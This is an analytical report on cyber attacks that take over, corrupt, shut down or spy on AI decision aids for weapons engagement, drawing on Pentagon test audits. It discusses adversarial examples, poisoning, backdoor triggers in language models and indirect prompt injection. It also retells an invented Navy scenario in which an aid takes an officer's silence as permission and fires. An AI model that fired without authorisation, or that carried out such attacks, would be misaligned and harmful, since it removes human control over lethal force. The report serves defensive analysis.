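# Cyber attacks that take over or shut down AI decision aids for weapons engagement

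## AI decision aids and the decision to fire

An AI decision aid for weapons engagement is software that advises a human on whether, when and with what to fire. It uses radar tracks, drone video, intercepted messages and similar data to estimate what the objects in view are, then gives an officer a recommendation. Armed forces want such aids because threats now come faster and in greater numbers than a person at a console can follow. But the aids depend on networks and data that an enemy has good reason to attack. An adversary who took control of an aid could make an airliner look like a bomber, or the reverse, and one who shut it down would leave a crew without help it had come to rely on. How much harm either attack does depends on how much of the engagement the software handles.

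### Aid and weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it. With a decision aid, a person still decides whether to fire. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision aids, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the Pentagon's use of these tools.

In their worked example, an analyst asks a decision aid for targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians into a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage beside each entry. The analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks again, this time for options using only aircraft or other assets already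 on station. The new option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the damage estimate changes. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

With these decision aids, nobody fires without a human order. But the commander chooses from a list generated by software, based on the software's own estimates, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people under time pressure can hardly verify such output independently. The distinction between a decision aid and a weapon matters a great deal for policy, but it is less clear in practice than it appears.

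A decision aid can use either of two broad kinds of software, which *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021) describes for defence engineers. In a handcrafted system, programmers turn expert knowledge into a long series of if-then rules. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from large sets of training data and may produce outputs that its makers did not foresee.

### An engagement in four steps

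Air defence is the hardest setting for an aid, because the whole engagement may last minutes or less. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) describes where an aid would fit. Five systems-engineering students at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), a US Navy graduate school in California, wrote it as a capstone report, referred to here as "the 2021 NPS risk study". Its scenarios are invented, and it describes a design rather than a system in service, because air and missile defence ran without AI at the time, according to the report. The design's four steps are sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment. Suppose a destroyer is patrolling contested waters and something appears on its radar.

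In the sense step, the ship's sensors detect the object, track it and gather data to identify it. The aid processes those data, maintains the track and assigns it an identity, while the operator supervises. Even at this step, the aid may lose the track, confuse several objects with one another, or label a friendly aircraft as a threat.

The decision to fire takes shape in the communicate step. The aid distributes the picture across the command network, calculates what the threat would hit and how badly, ranks it against other threats and recommends a course of action. The operator compares that recommendation with the crew's standing procedures, which contain planned responses to familiar situations, and the two may conflict. The step ends with an engagement command. Cruz and colleagues also place the choice between full automation and a human in the loop at this step, and they acknowledge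 that including a human slows the process.

Engaging a target means selecting a shooter, sending the launch command and launching the interceptor. Either the operator or the decision aid can do each step, depending on the mode. A mistake at this stage puts a live missile in the air, and Cruz and colleagues conclude that future designs need a manual override option.

Sensors and software do almost all of the kill assessment. The aid tracks the interceptor, assesses whether it destroyed the target, and reports a kill or a miss to the operator. The engagement ends after a kill and the sequence starts again after a miss. If the aid mistakes a miss for a kill, the crew turns its attention elsewhere while the threat is still inbound. If the aid reports a miss late, the crew may not have time for another shot.

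### Three degrees of automation

The 2021 NPS risk study separates a semi-automatic setting from an automatic one, but its "semi-automatic" setting covers everything from advice alone to carrying out operations under set conditions when time is short. That range is too wide for thinking about attacks, so it helps to split it in two. If the aid only advises, nothing happens until the operator approves. If it can act without approval, it proceeds at a set point unless the operator objects. In automatic mode, the aid runs the engagement with no human input after someone switches the mode on.

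A good test of which degree applies is what happens when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are confused or distracted. If the aid only advises, the ship holds fire, and a real missile gets through. If the aid acts unless someone objects, the ship fires and may hit a harmless object.

Cruz and colleagues open with an invented scene that shows how hard it can be to tell an aid's advice from a decision to fire. A newly qualified lieutenant on the night watch sees an alert that reports, with 95 per cent confidence, an inbound missile targeting the carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. A prompt asks whether to engage. He doubts the alert and telephones the captain. The aid has predicted his hesitation and is already charging the ship's laser. When the missile crosses a preset threshold, the laser fires and destroys it about 1.1 nautical miles from the carrier. The lieutenant never answered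 the prompt, but the aid treated the lack of an answer as permission, and the story gives no sign that he knew it would. They present the outcome as a success, and it was one, because the missile was real. If the track had been false, the laser would still have fired, wrongly and without an order from anyone on the ship.

Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* that the degree of automation should depend on how much decision risk is acceptable and how much time there is. The paper summarises the wider NPS project that included the risk study. People can weigh options when they have minutes, but when time is very short, an effective defence may need a more automated mode. This is sensible, but it gives the aid the most freedom when people have the least time to check it. The enemy can also influence when that happens, since a large enough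 salvo of fast missiles will push almost any crew towards automatic mode.

### Wrong and missed engagements

An engagement decision is the decision whether to fire at a particular object. It can fail in two ways. A wrong engagement is firing at something that should not have been fired at, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A missed engagement is failing to fire at a real threat in time, which includes deciding correctly but too late.

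Forces also engage the wrong targets without AI. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft. O'Connor compares it with the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The causes reported in the media include outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but not a cyber attack. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

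The 2021 NPS risk study also uses its destroyer example to illustrate a missed engagement. The ship's aid has observed many swarms of drones, all of them harmless and probably there to watch the ship. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not recognise it as a threat, based on its past data, and the drones attack. Cruz and colleagues also consider the reverse, in which the aid marks a harmless swarm as hostile and the ship fires on it. They suggest that this may pose no inherent safety concern, apart from the enemy attacks it might provoke. That seems fair for unmanned drones but would be absurd for an airliner, because the harm from a wrong engagement depends on what the object could turn out to be.

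### When to fire

The two kinds of error pull against each other. A crew that fires readily will miss few threats and hit more innocents; a cautious crew does the opposite. Elementary decision theory gives a rule for striking the balance. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, F the loss from a wrong engagement and M the loss from a missed one, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Then:

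- the expected loss from firing is (1 − p) × F, since firing does harm only if the object is not hostile;
- the expected loss from holding fire is p × M, since holding does harm only if it is.

Firing is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, and rearranging gives the threshold:

**fire when p > F / (F + M)**

Take F = 1 and M = 4, so that a missed threat is four times as bad as a wrong shot. The threshold is then 1/5, or 0.2, which means the crew should sometimes fire at an object that is probably harmless, because holding fire has a higher expected loss. Now let the true probability of a threat be 0.1. Firing has an expected loss of 0.9 and holding one of 0.4, so the crew should hold. Suppose that an attacker, or a fault, makes the aid show 0.25. The expected loss now appears to be 0.75 for firing and 1.0 for holding, so the rule favours firing. By applying the rule correctly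 to the false number, the crew more than doubles its real expected loss, from 0.4 to 0.9. An experienced officer might be suspicious of a jump to 99 per cent, but a move from 10 to 25 per cent looks like an ordinary update.

The same change in p, from 0.1 to 0.25, would not affect the decision if the threshold were much higher. With F = 9 and M = 1, roughly the case of a possible airliner approaching an empty stretch of sea, the crew needs p above 0.9 before it fires, so it holds fire at either value. A small false change in p alters the decision only when p is near the threshold. An attack could also leave p at 0.1 and make the aid overstate what the object would destroy. If F is 1 and M appears to be 10 instead of 4, the threshold drops to 1/11, about 0.09, and the crew fires. Cruz and colleagues list miscalculated threat impact among the dangers for the communicate step.

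The rule assumes that an interceptor always works. If it would stop a real missile only half the time but would almost certainly hit an airliner, firing gives less protection for the same risk, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.2 to 1/3. The rule also assumes that the crew must fire now or never. Early in an engagement they can wait for another radar return or try to raise the aircraft by radio, so the rule applies only at the last moment when a shot would still succeed. Crews do not do this calculation in combat. Someone has done something like it beforehand, when setting the rules of engagement or a threshold like the one in the lieutenant's story.

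A deeper difficulty is estimating p, which depends on both the aircraft's trajectory and whether its pilot means harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models are lacking. An aid can compute the trajectory from physics, but not the pilot's intent. The display may not show p at all. The lieutenant's alert gave a 95 per cent probability that the carrier was the target, but stated as fact that the blip was a missile.

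### Present use

The best-documented decision aid in service is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how users carry out a strike with it. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. The user selects one, and an algorithm proposes aircraft or other assets that could hit it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources.

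Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Every US combatant command uses it, and so do some NATO allies. But the user count overstates how many people have any part in engagement decisions. Maven has replaced several older systems and is spreading into logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), so a supply officer checking munitions stocks also counts as a user.

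The war with Iran is better evidence of how the aid affects targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what CSIS estimates was possible before it, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Officially, then, the aid only advises. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small". A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. No one person faced that pace, because many teams work in parallel, but it gives some sense of how brief a review could become.

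Other armed forces use similar tools. Israel has used systems such as Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets for years, and Central Command reportedly used a Maven-like tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthi movement in Yemen, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). In the analysis's one defensive example, the head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

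Nearly all of this evidence concerns picking targets on the ground, where a crew often has minutes or hours to decide. There is much less public evidence on AI aids for a ship or battery facing an incoming missile, even though the case for letting the software act alone is strongest there.

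## Four kinds of attack on a decision aid

Cyber attacks on a ship's decision aid differ in what the crew sees and in what would fix the aid. In a 2021 summary of the Naval Postgraduate School's work on weapons engagement, Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the school, and colleagues list four outcomes of a cyber attack: the adversary controls the system, corrupts its outcomes, jams it or shuts it down, or gains access to it and compromises its decision information.

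They give each outcome only a phrase, so an example may help. Suppose an airliner is approaching a destroyer whose aid only advises.

- In a takeover, the adversary decides what the aid shows, recommends or commands. The adversary can label the airliner a bomber, watch what the ship does, and then change the label again.
- In corruption, the adversary makes the aid's output wrong without commanding the aid. The aid misidentifies the airliner, but the adversary cannot simply tell it what to display next.
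- In a shutdown, the aid is unavailable or too slow to be useful, and the crew must identify the airliner without it.
- In disclosure, the aid works properly, but the adversary learns what it shows or how it arrives at its recommendations.

*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) omits disclosure and lists only the other three kinds of attack, perhaps because disclosure changes nothing on the screen. Disclosure can still help cause a missed engagement, because an enemy who knows the probability threshold at which a ship fires can plan an approach that stays just below it. The 2022 list also replaces corrupted outcomes with the injection of corrupt data, a narrower category that leaves out an enemy who disguises a missile launcher as a lorry without touching the data.

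### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can learn what a system holds. Integrity means that outsiders cannot distort its data or behaviour, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Disclosure breaches confidentiality, corruption breaches integrity and shutdown breaches availability. Takeover breaches integrity first, but it can usually breach the other two as well, because an attacker who controls an aid can usually read its data and switch it off.

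*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same three properties. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal: availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

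| Outcome | Security property | Closest NIST goal | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Integrity, and usually the other two | Integrity violation, if the attack works through the model | Remove the intruder and rebuild from a clean copy |
| Corruption | Integrity | Integrity violation | Find the false input or training data |
| Shutdown | Availability | Availability breakdown | Restore the service or work without it |
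| Disclosure | Confidentiality | Privacy compromise | Change whatever the enemy has learned |

The match in the table is only approximate. NIST's "integrity violation" covers any attack that makes the output serve the adversary's aims, whether the adversary is steering the aid or has planted an error in it. The difference matters on a ship because an adversary in control can adapt to what the crew does, while a planted error stays the same. Vassilev and colleagues also leave ordinary cyber attacks on the underlying computers to other taxonomies. Their scheme therefore doesn't cover an intruder who steals an administrator's password and changes a firing threshold, although this is clearly a takeover.

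Some bad advice has also been classed as lost availability. In an early experiment, researchers fed a spam filter junk emails padded with words from legitimate mail, until it blocked so much real mail that it was useless. But the filter was still running, and an air-defence aid in that state would be dangerous for as long as the crew trusted it. The attack is therefore corruption until the crew stop using the aid, and a shutdown after that.

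Misuse enablement has no real counterpart among Johnson's four kinds of attack. The nearest case is a force's own analyst manipulating an aid into proposing a strike that its settings should rule out, but the analyst is a user rather than an enemy.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, by contrast defines "AI corruption" broadly, to include wrong results, denial of use and exposed secrets, whether deliberate or not. Even fog that distorts a sensor's data counts as corruption. This definition suits a test engineer, who has to catch bad output whatever its cause, but it is less useful to a crew deciding whether to look for an intruder or wait for the weather to clear.

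### Where the boundaries blur

Jamming a radar shuts down the aid, even though it leaves the software untouched, because the crew loses advice it needs. Cruz and colleagues similarly count the physical loss of a sensor or communication line as a direct attack. If the aid instead keeps displaying the last known track, or fills the gap with a guess, at its usual confidence, the attack is corruption, because the output is wrong rather than missing. Switching to a spare copy of the aid would not help in either case, because the spare relies on the same radar. The crew needs a different sensor and a display that shows when data is old.

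Now suppose the enemy transmits signals that make the radar report aircraft that do not exist. The aid processes each false track correctly and recommends firing at empty air. This is corruption, because the enemy controls some of the evidence but not the aid. Cleaning the aid's computers would not help, but checking the tracks against an independent sensor might expose the false ones. If there are enough false tracks to overload the aid, the attack becomes a shutdown. If the enemy has learned exactly how the aid responds to each kind of track, it can nearly dictate the aid's recommendations through the false tracks, and the attack is effectively a takeover.

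An attack can effectively shut down an aid by slowing it, even if the aid still appears to be working. Suppose a ship must launch within 60 seconds of detecting a missile, and its aid normally gives a recommendation after 15. If an attack stretches this to 70 seconds, every figure on the screen may be right, but the crew can no longer use it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise include timeliness in their definition of availability, "timely and reliable access", and describe attacks that slow a model by submitting inputs that take unusually long to process. A check that the aid is running would miss the problem, so the crew needs a time limit after which it stops waiting. Delay is worse when the aid acts unless someone objects. If the prompt arrives late and the firing deadline does not move, the operator loses the time to object, so a slow aid can cause a wrong engagement as well as a missed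 one.

An insider with valid credentials can carry out any of the four kinds of attack, so insider access is not a separate kind. Copying the threat library is disclosure, mislabelling training data is corruption, disabling a server is a shutdown, and changing the settings so that the aid fires when the insider chooses is a takeover. The National Academies recommend "zero trust", which means checking identity and authority at every access instead of trusting everyone inside the network. That would confine an analyst to an analyst's permissions, but a person whose job is to label training images would pass every check while labelling them wrongly. Review by a second person is a better remedy for mislabelling. It would also catch honest mistakes, which are internal failures but leave the same record.

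### Deceptive inputs

Takeover and disclosure normally require the attacker to break into the system. Corruption may require only control over what the aid observes, so strong network defences do not rule it out. The National Academies make this point about camouflage, concealment and deception, all of which predate computers.

Machine learning models can also be deceived by changes that a person would ignore. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which a few stickers on a road sign made an image classifier misread it, and printed spectacle frames made a face-recognition system mistake one person for another. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which fools people as well as machines, these changes leave the object recognizable to a person, so operators have some protection if they see the image and not just the model's label.

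An attacker needs no inside knowledge of the model. Researchers can typically find a deceptive image in fewer than 1,000 attempts by submitting inputs and watching the answers. An enemy would not get 1,000 attempts at a destroyer's aid and see the answers, but a deception designed against one model often works on another, so the enemy could practise on a substitute. The deception would then have to keep working as distance, angle and light change, which is harder against software that must first find an object in a scene than against software that only classifies a prepared picture.

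The National Academies found that most of this research assumes free access to the model, which is unlikely given the protections on fielded Air Force systems. They also found that the research's standard test data are inadequate for simulating an attack in operations, and that the effect of such attacks on people working with AI was poorly understood. Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a fielded aid would fail.

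Criminals seem to manage with simpler methods than calculating the best possible change to an image. Vassilev and colleagues recount a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fake websites had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to deceive the detector, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. An enemy force might well rely on decoys and paint before trying anything mathematical.

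Developers can train a model on correctly labelled deceptive examples. This makes the model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary data, so a ship's crew would have to accept more everyday errors in exchange for protection against an attack that might never come. Published defences also have a poor record. One group of researchers tried to defeat 13 of them and succeeded every time.

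### The harmless drones

An enemy can also change what the aid learns. The destroyer in the 2021 NPS risk study had met so many harmless drones that its aid failed to recognise an attack. Those encounters could have happened by chance, but Cruz and colleagues also describe a deliberate version. An adversary repeatedly sends a small swarm of harmless drones so that the aid learns to classify such swarms as non-hostile. It later sends a similar swarm that is armed. The aid marks these drones as harmless, which gives the attack a better chance of getting through.

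A simple model shows how this could alter a decision. Suppose that the aid estimates the chance that a small swarm is hostile with a common rule for small samples:

**p = (hostile swarms seen + 1) / (all swarms seen + 2)**

After eight swarms, four of them hostile, p is 5/10, or 0.5. If the enemy then flies k harmless swarms, p becomes 5/(10 + k). Fifteen harmless flights bring p down to the firing threshold of 0.2 from the earlier example, and forty bring it down to 0.1. A crew that would have fired on the next swarm would then hold fire. A real classifier would also weigh speed, height and formation, and its estimates would not follow this formula exactly, but repeated harmless examples could push them in the same direction.

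The mistake is to count the forty flights as independent evidence about swarms in general, when a single enemy chose to make all of them. A search for wrong labels would find nothing, because the drones were real and harmless and the aid labelled them correctly.

The attack works only if the aid learns from what it observes in service. A model that stays fixed after training would be unaffected until its developers retrained it on those observations. Cruz and colleagues recommend updating the training data monthly to protect against misidentification. This is sensible when enemy equipment changes, but here it would add the lure flights to the training data each month unless someone screened the observations first. The National Academies call this an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data, since the enemy supplies some of it.

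There is no public case of anyone doing this to a weapons aid, but the known cases of poisoning, as researchers call the manipulation of training data, follow the same pattern. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Their documented exceptions are systems that kept learning from the public:

- Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users had corrupted it in less than 24 hours.
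- Attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, so that it misclassified that family.

### Hidden triggers

Poisoning can be more selective. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples to the training data that teach a model to behave normally until it meets a particular pattern, called a trigger. The first demonstration, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier worked well on ordinary images but put any image with the patch in the attacker's chosen class. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker must influence both the training data and the later inputs. An enemy force would find the later inputs easier to influence, because it controls the appearance of the aircraft and vehicles that the aid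 observes.

Earlier studies of large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of documents, assumed that an attacker would have to alter a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

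The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier work assumed a share of 0.1 per cent, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The success of two other triggers also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. One switched a model's language from English to German. The other, which the team introduced during fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data a hundredfold made little difference. The models also behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed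 almost the right phrase would have noticed nothing.

The results from Souly and colleagues are strong evidence that a large volume of clean data does not dilute a planted trigger, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small compared with leading models. They are much weaker evidence that 250 documents could make a targeting aid overlook a missile launcher. An aid that produces gibberish is effectively shut down, and a crew would notice at once. Planting a selective error may take more examples, a question the study leaves open.

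They also did not test whether the trigger survives the further training that developers give a model before release, and they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits them with showing that the trigger survives, which is more than they claim. It correctly notes that earlier studies measured what chatbots write, not what an AI agent does with its tools.

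A radar or video classifier is a different kind of model, and usually learns from far fewer examples. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that most research on image models concerns classifying whole pictures, though more recent work covers finding objects within a scene, which is closer to what a targeting aid does. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tested models that detect faults in computer-controlled physical equipment, with triggers in 10 to 40 per cent of the data. The models performed well on clean data and failed when the trigger was present.

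Those percentages are far larger than 0.00016 per cent, but 10 per cent was the lowest share tested, and a smaller one might also work. The absolute numbers may also be closer than the percentages are. In a set of 2,500 labelled radar tracks, 10 per cent would be 250 poisoned tracks. The figure of 250 may not carry over to models trained on such data, but a small military data set is not obviously safer than a vast public one.

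*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) explains why armed forces may not keep all their training data in-house. Good labelled data are scarce, so a force may use open data sets or adapt a model that someone else has trained, and either could contain a trigger. The paper deals with software that detects network intrusions, so a trigger could also be in the system that protects the aid.

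The National Academies consider it infeasible to test for every possible trigger, so testing before deployment offers limited reassurance. They recommend restricting access to training data and monitoring the aid's performance in use. Monitoring should reveal a general decline in performance, but it is less likely to reveal a trigger that the enemy saves for a single attack.

### Instructions hidden in text

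An aid that uses a language model to read reports, messages or web pages can also be attacked through the text it reads. The model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them, so it may follow instructions that an outsider has written into the material. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The ranked target list in the policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways drew partly on social media posts by nearby civilians, and an enemy can write such posts too. An aid that only processes radar tracks, with no language model, does not have this weakness.

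The technique can produce all four of Johnson's outcomes. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which hidden text made a model give false summaries or suppress certain sources, which is corruption. Other hidden instructions made the model do a long task before answering, or made it leak private data. If the model can operate other software, an injected instruction can redirect it to a task the attacker chooses, which amounts to a takeover for as long as the model follows the instruction.

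*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition to attack AI agents that use tools, write code and operate computers. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 of them, about 3 per cent, succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have since replaced both models. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models, so an attacker might not need to know which model a decision aid uses.

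Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is a concern if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass one half at the 139th. The competition's attempts were not independent, though, and an enemy outside a classified network would rarely learn which of its attempts had worked. None of the three settings was military, so a navy cannot use these rates to estimate how often its own aid would fail. Developers evidently do not regard the problem as solved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds of a public competition of this kind running through August 2026, as well as a new three-week bounty for successful attacks.

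Existing defences do not stop every injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions. In a decision aid, the model that reads outside text could send summaries to an analyst but be unable to change a track's identity or a firing threshold. An injected instruction could still add a false sentence to a summary, but it could not take control of the aid.

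## Taking control of the aid

The argument that a takeover is unlikely has three premises. The first is that outsiders cannot reach the aid because it is not on the internet. The second is that the military networks it does use are closed and will stay closed. The third is that the people running the system would notice any intruders and remove them before they did any harm.

An attacker has to get past all three obstacles, so a gap in one does not make takeover likely. The argument fails only if a capable enemy could get past all three in the same attack. The public evidence on this comes mostly from tests in which the Pentagon's own staff play the enemy, because armed forces rarely publish details of real intrusions.

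### The missing internet connection

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials running weapon programmes for *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Several officials thought weapons were more secure than other computer systems, and noted that weapons typically had no direct internet connection. The auditors answered that weapons have other ways in, such as USB drives, compact discs, and radio and radar receivers. Some weapons also connect to an electrical or other support system that is online.

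A decision aid is likely to have many such connections, because its purpose is to combine data from many places. Most data feeds are far less useful to an attacker than a software update. But even an isolated aid needs updates, maps and a current threat library, and whoever brings them in may also bring in malicious code.

The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and the usual explanation is that someone carried the malware in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. Most experts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

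Cyber attacks can also enter by radio, through an antenna instead of a network cable. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. In its account of fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyber attacks using radio signals had caused critical disruptions to missions. Disrupting a mission is less than taking control of a system.

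Test teams also try to get into military sites in person. They carried out nine missions against the sites' physical security in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and at multiple sites they found weaknesses that gave access to the computers. Keeping an aid off the internet is still worthwhile because it shuts out the many attackers who try whatever they can reach remotely. It does much less against a state that can send or bribe someone to get inside.

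### Inside a closed network

The tests that GAO reviewed are evidence against the second premise. Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found that nearly all the major weapon systems they tested during development had vulnerabilities that could make a mission fail. One team of two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Once inside, testers could often move through the rest of the system and give themselves more permissions. One team made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Another took over the operators' terminals, watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system.

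The testers mostly used basic tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and others looked up default passwords that nobody had changed. In one case the programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could physically reach the equipment.

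Programme officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because testers had received more information about the systems, and more access to them, than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) dismissed this objection. They told GAO that real enemies do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access helps a short test imitate a capable attacker. Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours.

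The objection does weaken the most quoted numbers, an hour and a day, because they measure how fast a team can work with a head start, not how likely an outsider is to succeed. But an administrator's password that someone can guess in nine seconds is a flaw whether or not the testers had inside information. The testers also worked under restrictions that an enemy would not. For example, one system ran partly on its contractor's corporate network, which the team was not allowed to attack.

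GAO withheld the names of the systems, so the public cannot tell whether any of them advised on firing. The systems were still in development, and their makers could have fixed the faults before delivery. The audit, now eight years old, is good evidence that an attacker who reached a weapon system of that period could often take it over, but much weaker evidence of how often an enemy would reach one.

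### More recent tests

The newer results are somewhat better. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would meet in combat and rated six survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, had passed. The improvement may be real, but the 2025 sample is small. If each of the 12 systems had a 30 per cent chance of passing, six or more would pass about one time in eight.

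DOT&E also found that its red teams, which imitate enemy hackers, were having more trouble getting into networks and staying there. This is probably the best recent evidence for the second premise. But the same report says the red teams need more resources to increase their capabilities, so their own limits may explain some of the difficulty.

Another of its findings concerns the digital certificates that the Pentagon issues to workstations, servers and other devices to control which of them can connect to its networks, including the closed, secret one. In reports of 2021 and 2023, DOT&E judged that the part of the system handling device certificates would not survive an attacker of moderate ability. The programme office then dealt with all but one of the problems, but it ran no further operational cyber test of that part before the NSA declared the whole system fully deployed in April 2025.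 The repairs may well hold, but no test under realistic attack has confirmed that they do.

Testing can also catch problems early. DOT&E wrote six assessments of the Joint Fires Network, which helps American forces coordinate strikes across the services, and the developers could start fixing potential vulnerabilities while still building the network. The system in the report most like the destroyer's aid is the Army's new command system for air and missile defence, which soldiers use to direct radars and engage threats. Its test plan includes a mock cyber attack, but the results will go into a classified report. DOT&E was also still developing its methods for testing systems that use AI.

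The office now has fewer people for this work, because the Secretary of Defense ordered it to shrink in May 2025. Staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 the month after and 45 by January 2026. Posts in the cyber assessment programme fell from ten to five but recovered to nine, so cyber testing lost a smaller share of its posts than the rest of the office. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025.

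Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in areas they did not know well. They warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The gap in oversight is widest for weapons that the Pentagon buys through a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A decision aid bought that way could enter service without the office ever examining it. If fewer vulnerabilities are reported over the next few years, that may be partly because fewer people are looking for them.

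### The Army's prototype

An internal US Army memo from September 2025 describes what can go wrong when command software is developed quickly. The memo concerns Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence technology company Anduril leads the team building it, and the team includes Palantir, the maker of Maven. Reuters and the trade publication Breaking Defense reported on the memo that October.

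The Army's chief technology officer wrote that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw what, see what they were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment.

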